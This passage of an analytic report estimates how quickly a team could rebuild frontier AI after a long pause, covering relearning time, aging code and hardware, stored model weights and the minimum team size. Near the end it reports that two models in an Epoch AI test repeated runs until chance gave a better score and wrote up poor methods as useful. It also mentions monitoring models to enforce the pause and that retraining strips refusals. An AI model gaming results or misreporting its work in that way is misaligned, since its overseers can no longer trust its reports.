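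A restart team would have less help than DeepSeek did. DeepSeek's engineers could read new papers every week, study the open models their rivals had just released and hire graduates who already knew the methods. They also used the same chips and software as thousands of other companies doing similar work, so when they hit a fault, somebody had usually reported it online. After thirty years of a strict pause, a restart team might still have the papers, but it would no longer have a community of people working on the same problems.

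### How long relearning would take

Nobody has worked on frontier AI for very long. OpenAI built GPT-3 in 2020, only six years before the models of late 2026. An optimist could reasonably conclude that a new generation would need about six years to regain the expertise lost during the pause.

Newcomers might even be faster than the original researchers, because they would know which methods had worked. Barnett's list of 36 innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 allows a rough estimate. If each took Raff's average of 218.8 days to reproduce, all 36 would take about 22 person-years, or five months for a team of 50. At Raff's success rate, about 13 would fail on the first attempt, and the team would have to find alternatives or do without them. Understanding the published ideas would probably take months, and making them work together on thousands of chips would be harder.

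DeepSeek gives some idea of how long that takes. The company started in 2023, and published its first large model in January 2024 and DeepSeek-V3 that December. By the usual rule of thumb, and counting only the parameters that a model uses for each token, the first took about $8 \times 10^{23}$ operations and DeepSeek-V3 about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$. So the company needed no more than two years to reach the second figure, and the size of its training runs grew about 4.1-fold in the last eleven months. If a new team kept growing at that pace until it could train a model with $10^{27}$ operations, a plausible size for a frontier model of 2026, it would need another

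$$11 \times \frac{\ln\left(10^{27}/(3.3\times10^{24})\right)}{\ln 4.1} \approx 45\ \text{months}$$

That makes nearly six years in all. The pace may have depended as much on how many chips DeepSeek could get as on how fast its staff learned, so a team with more chips might be faster. But DeepSeek's staff already had years of research experience when they started.

The table gives rough estimates for a team of a few hundred able people with no veterans. They assume the team has enough chips and that its members already know the theory and have trained small models.

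| What survives | To match DeepSeek-V3 | To match a $10^{27}$-operation model |
|---|---|---|
| Papers, and code for smaller models | 2–4 years | 6–10 years |
| Full code, data, logs and intermediate copies | 1–2 years | 3–5 years |

The lower ends of the first row come from DeepSeek's track record. The upper ends are higher because newcomers would have no active field to learn from. The second row rests on a guess that a full record would halve the time. Ten years is longer than the pioneers took to get from GPT-3 to the models of 2026, but they had thousands of people, growing supplies of chips and staff who had already trained GPT-3.

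These estimates depend heavily on the rules of the pause. If the rules capped only computing power, universities could still produce suitable recruits. If they also stopped AI research and teaching, the first recruits after the pause would need perhaps two or three more years to learn the basics.

Veterans would save only some of this time because, by the earlier estimate, ten of them would need up to six years to train a team of 200. A project without any veterans could therefore be only a few years behind one with a handful, provided it had a good written record and could tolerate mistakes.

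Newcomers would probably relearn how to make a model safe more slowly than how to make it capable. Collins found a similar difference when he studied lasers and then gravitational-wave detection. It was obvious when a TEA laser worked, because its beam could make the laboratory wall smoke. But physicists trying to detect gravitational waves could not agree on whether their detectors worked, since nobody knew what a working detector should show. A restart team can check how well its model predicts text, but neither the team nor the old logs can provide an equally clear check on whether the model will do what its makers intend.

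### What decades of new computers would add

Papers would probably age better than code. Raff found no relationship between a paper's year of publication and his chance of reproducing it, although most of the papers he tried dated from 2000 or later. He could turn an old paper's equations into a program for a modern computer. Old code depends on other software and often on a particular chip, so by 2056 a restart team might be able to read the training code of 2026 but not run it.

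Chips fail, and a museum could hardly keep thousands of them working for thirty years, so the team probably could not rely on stored computers. It could write software that imitates the old machines, which would be useful for checking small calculations but probably far too slow for a large training run. Most likely, the team would rewrite the training program for the computers of its own time and check each part against the old results.

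If the pause allowed existing models to run, companies would have moved them to new chips every few years, so the code that turns text into predictions would already be up to date. The team would still have to rewrite the code that adjusts the weights and splits training across thousands of chips.

New hardware could also make parts of the old record misleading. The K2 team's logs record how often machines failed and how quickly software could restart a run on the chips of the 2020s. New chips might fail less often or in different ways, and might do arithmetic at a different precision, which can affect whether training stays stable. A beginner could copy an old setting exactly and get a worse result, much as the laser builders wasted effort on electrodes that didn't need to be precise.

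No one seems to have measured how long it takes to revive a large training program after decades. For a pause of twenty years or more, adding one to three years to the figures in the table seems reasonable. The addition would be closer to one year if governments paid a few engineers to update the code every five years or so and test it on small runs. Faster computers could save some of the time by letting the team do more practice runs each year. But Scher and colleagues propose banning research into better AI chips, so that benefit might be small.

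These estimates hold only if the chips exist. Scher and colleagues think rebuilding the chip industry could take a decade or more if governments had dismantled it. The new team could spend much of that time learning on whatever smaller computers remained, and might know how to train a frontier model before it had the machines to do it.

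## Whether stored AI models could replace the missing experts

A restart team without veterans might still have the models they built. Unlike a laser, an AI model can explain how to build others of its kind, write much of the code and run experiments. If somebody copies its weights correctly, the model will contain the same knowledge about training in 2056 as it did in 2026, and the team can run a thousand copies at once.

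A stored model could serve as an engineer who runs the training code, a researcher who chooses experiments or a tutor who teaches newcomers. Tests from 2026 give strong evidence about engineering, mixed evidence about research and very little about teaching.

### Running the training code

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. Each agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to run the model, and rented chips for experiments. The agents reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote full papers. When four rented machines kept crashing because a system folder was missing, an agent found the cause and fixed it. People had to repair only one technical fault, a bug in the software that controlled the agents. Nine of eleven collaborators had predicted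 that the agents would get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

Another test came closer to having one model train another from start to finish. *A-Evolve-Training* (Shi, He and colleagues) describes an Amazon system that worked for several weeks on a 30-billion-parameter model. With no person involved, it changed the data and the training recipe, launched runs, read the results and decided what to keep. The resulting model scored 0.86 in a public reasoning contest, where the best human entry scored 0.87, and came 8th of roughly 4,000. However, the system started from a model that had already been trained, so it never had to manage pretraining, which takes most of the chips and causes many of the faults.

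Agents have worked on pretraining only at a very small scale. Prime Intellect, an AI company, ran 153 tests in which 18 models tried on their own to train a tiny language model faster. Each test used eight chips for up to eight days. Kirgis and colleagues list this work among the cases where agents beat a human baseline. But the company isn't convinced that methods from such contests would work on larger models or that anyone would use them in real training.

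OpenRSI, an early-stage project with academic and industry partners, is preparing larger tests, including a pretraining task that takes 18,432 hours of H100 time. This is about $7 \times 10^{22}$ operations by MIRI's figures for that chip. Training DeepSeek-V3 took nearly 50 times as many.

Models are also good at running existing code. CORE-Bench tests whether they can reproduce published studies using the original code and data. Their score rose from 21.5 percent in September 2024 to 95.5 percent in December 2025, according to *AI R&D Automation*, a second-hand summary. They do much worse without the code, as the RECLAIM results showed. A stored model would therefore be most useful to a restart team that also had the old training programs.

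The length of the work also matters. *Automating AI Research* (2026), from Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's newsletter Import AI, reports that in 2022 the best models could complete tasks that took a skilled person about 30 seconds, with a 50% success rate. By spring 2026, they could complete tasks of about 12 hours at the same rate. A frontier training run lasts for months, and a project could not accept an engineer who failed half the time. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) later tested six models on ordinary work at Epoch AI and found that none met the standard expected of an employee.

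Even so, people with a better model do engineering work much faster. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to speed up a fine-tuning program. METR, which evaluates AI models, randomly gave each participant either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight.

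### Choosing experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models choose experiments, separately from how well they program. It used eight new research tasks, on subjects such as fine-tuning and choosing pretraining data. The model under test could only describe experiments and interpret the results. Another model, the same one in every test, wrote the code and ran it on a single H100 for up to 40 hours per attempt.

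Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 experts, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. At least two tried each task under the same conditions, and the best attempt became the standard for that task. The main measure was

$$\text{compute multiplier} = \frac{\text{chip hours the expert needed to reach a score}}{\text{chip hours the model needed to reach it}}$$

so a model that took 20 hours to match an expert's 40-hour result would score 2. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. It was therefore probably more efficient than the best experts, though the size of its lead is very uncertain. One of its attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's.

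The tasks suited the models partly because each came with a quick, reliable score, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, the multiplier of an older model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54, but four tasks are too few to be sure the drop is real.

Models were also worse than experts at recognising chance results. The strongest experts measured how much the score varied between identical runs, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. The K2 team faced the problem of telling real effects from chance when its small models gave mixed results on halving the text per training step.

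The experiments were also tiny. Forty hours on an H100 comes to about $1.5 \times 10^{20}$ operations, and a frontier run of $10^{27}$ is nearly seven million times larger. So TasteVal doesn't test whether a model can tell which small-scale results will hold at full scale, and that may be the judgement a restart team would miss most.

Restarting would mostly mean repeating known methods, which is easier than inventing new ones. Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 of the models' final submissions and found none with a truly new component. The better ones mostly combined published ideas. The experts didn't invent anything either, and 72 percent of their submissions also combined published ideas. A team that followed a recipe from 2026 could make a lot of progress with this kind of research.

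Tests that demand invention therefore set a higher standard than a restart would. In one such test, reported in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI gave Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 chip hours each to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper that neither model had seen. In the published method, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Fable 5 made no real improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35 percent of the published method's gain on a generous reading, but 15 percent after correcting for how much it slowed training.

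The follow-up tests are more relevant to a restart, but their results were disappointing. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 came out later and were probably trained on the paper. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding the published method, while Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and stopped after several bad results. Epoch AI also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of the three matched the original result, so a model may be unable to reproduce a method even when it has the published description. A restart team with a full record would also have the original code, which should help a great deal.

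Kirgis and colleagues saw a similar weakness in their two agents, whose research was much worse than their engineering. The researchers who wrote the unpublished papers graded the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6, and both scores were clear rejections. The agents had started with sensible ideas, close to the researchers' own, but dropped them after small, weak tests. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both finished with more than half of their budget for running the model unspent.

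Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. But a repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same problems. A restart team wouldn't need its models to write original papers, but models that give up too early would also be worse at finding hidden faults such as Hugging Face's seed bug.

### Teaching newcomers

A stored model could tutor every recruit at once, whereas a few veterans would need several years to build up a team. It could also turn old records into exercises. For example, it could show a recruit the K2 team's logs up to a jump in the loss, have the recruit decide how far to rewind training, and then show what the engineers did. A recruit could see more failures this way in a month than most engineers see in years.

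Nobody seems to have tested whether people can learn to train frontier AI from an existing model. *The Tragedy of the Cognitive Commons* (Lovett, 2026) cites an experiment in which people had AI help with a task meant to build a skill. They did significantly better with the help, but the advantage disappeared once they worked alone. They used AI to get the task done, so the result may not apply to an AI tutor that makes its pupils work out the answer first. It does suggest that a team in a hurry would learn little if a model could do the work for them.

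Like Ide, Lovett worries that AI is taking over the tasks from which people learn, and he adds that people need the skills they gain from those tasks to check an AI's work. He calls the decline of whole professions a prediction, not something anyone has observed. If he is right, expertise could start to decline before a pause. A junior engineer in 2026 who lets a model write the code and read the logs may have less judgement after five years than her predecessors had, and the 500 veterans in the age-based model would then include some who had seldom diagnosed a fault themselves.

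### What the models may not know

A model learns mainly from what people have written, so it could have the same gaps as the written record. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar et al., 2026) makes this argument about laboratory science. Published papers leave out which procedures need undocumented adjustments and which ideas several groups tried and dropped, so training on more papers wouldn't fill these gaps. In one chemistry study the paper cites, a program trained on unpublished failed experiments outperformed experienced chemists at predicting the right conditions for making new compounds.

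Bisht and colleagues limit their argument to the natural sciences, where checking an idea is slow and the result may be hard to interpret. They accept that AI can work more independently in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof in seconds. Training AI models falls in between. A small training run gives results within hours, so an agent can make up for missing know-how by experimenting. But some faults appear only after weeks of training on thousands of chips, and experimenting at that scale is very expensive.

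The leading companies have useful knowledge they haven't published. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic showed METR internal evidence of how much AI speeds up its research, then removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It said it did this to withhold information that could help other developers. A model trained only on public text would lack this information too.

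Companies could fill some of the gaps in their stored models' knowledge before their staff left. Engineers now do much of their work by giving instructions to AI agents, and the transcripts record what they asked for and what they corrected. A government could have each company train a final version of its model on those transcripts, along with the company's logs and internal messages. This would probably capture more of the engineers' judgement than any manual, but anyone running a secret AI project would have a strong reason to steal the resulting model.

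A restart team would also have to decide how far to trust the old models. In Epoch AI's test, both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol repeated nearly identical runs until one scored better by chance, and their write-ups made poor methods look useful. Owen and Bye conclude that a person would have to check all such work carefully. If the pause had begun because people didn't trust AI systems, a careful project could hardly let one build its successor unsupervised.

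### Whether usable copies would survive

Keeping the weights is technically easy. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, and its weights take up about 700 gigabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard disk. Disks fail, so the weights would have to be copied every few years and the copies checked, but a national archive could do this very cheaply. DeepSeek also published the weights, so people all over the world have copies, and no government could be sure of destroying them all.

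The best models would be easier to lose, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep their weights secret. A company might delete the weights if it went bankrupt during a pause, or if a government that considered the models dangerous ordered it to. A restart team would then have only the published models, which usually trail the best secret ones. Jaffe and Sherburn found that the compute multiplier of the best models had doubled about every three months since December 2025. At that pace, a published model six months behind would choose experiments only about a quarter as efficiently.

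For the same reason, much depends on when the pause begins. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, say that models' research abilities are also getting harder to measure. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that without a deliberate slowdown, an AI system that a company would prefer to all its human researchers will probably arrive in 2027. They published in a hurry and warned of possible errors, but if they are right, a pause that began in 2028 could leave behind a model able to restart the field with hardly any experts, while one that began at the end of 2026 would leave only the models described here.

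A restart team would also need computers that could run the weights. Companies that kept their models in service during the pause would have software for the latest chips. If governments had dismantled the AI chips, the team would have to use ordinary servers. DeepSeek-V3 uses about 37 billion parameters for each token, so at one byte per parameter a computer has to read about 37 gigabytes from memory per token. A large ordinary server that reads 400 gigabytes a second could produce at most about 11 tokens a second.

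That is fast enough for a tutor with one pupil, but too slow for much research. In the TasteVal setup where Opus 5.0 did best, the model had to keep working between experiments until it had written 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. Writing that many tokens would take five hours on such a server.

The rules of the pause might also forbid using the models for AI research, as ControlAI's plan would. Companies could monitor for such requests and train their models to refuse them. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 already refused to work on one of the eight TasteVal tasks. These measures would do little to stop people with their own copy of the weights, since further training can usually remove refusals. They would work better on law-abiding engineers, who would reach the restart without having used the models to train anything large.

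### How many experienced people a project would still need

Stored models would shrink the minimum team only if people could check their work faster than they could do it themselves. Let $M$ be the old minimum, $s$ the share of the work that models do, and $c$ the time it takes to check a piece of work as a fraction of the time it takes to do it. The new minimum is

$$M' = M\left[(1-s) + sc\right]$$

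If models do 80 percent of the work and checking that work takes a quarter as long as doing it, $M'$ is 40 percent of $M$. The table applies this ratio to the three earlier estimates and shows how long a worldwide project could still find enough veterans to recall.

| Old minimum | With stored models | Veterans last, old minimum | Veterans last, with models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 80 | 20 years | 32 years |
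| 50 | 20 | 35 years | 41 years |
| 20 | 8 | 41 years | 46 years |

The smaller team adds 5 to 12 years to the limits, and adds the least to the longest ones because so many of the veterans would reach their seventies at about the same time.

The time people spend checking the models' work limits how much the team can shrink. If checking took as long as doing the work, the team wouldn't shrink at all. If models did all the work and checking it took a quarter as long, a project that once needed 50 experienced people would still need about 13.

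The 80 percent figure is a guess, and better data would require assessing the work task by task. Epoch AI has started doing this. It listed more than sixty tasks in a frontier company's research, and its staff used their own judgement to rate how far current AI automates each one, from 0 to 5.

Another approach is to look at how much faster the companies now work. Lifland and colleagues report that METR thinks Anthropic is making progress at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. On their reading, AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast. If that speedup could replace staff one for one, about 29 people could do the work of 50. The true reduction could be larger, because Anthropic is also slowed by a chip shortage that more capable staff can't fix. It could be smaller, because Anthropic's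 engineers have recent practice and know when to doubt a model.

Stored models would help most where a small team had nobody for a particular job. Ten veterans who each knew one of the six jobs would probably leave at least one job uncovered, but a stored model contains some knowledge of all six. The veterans could use it for the jobs none of them knew, though they would be poor judges of its work.

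Stored models might also reduce the time needed by a team with no veterans. With the full written record but no help from stored models, such a team would take an estimated three to five years to match a frontier model of 2026. If stored models sped it up as much as they seem to have sped up Anthropic, it would take about two to three years. With only papers and code for smaller models, the same speedup would shorten the work from six to ten years to about four to six.
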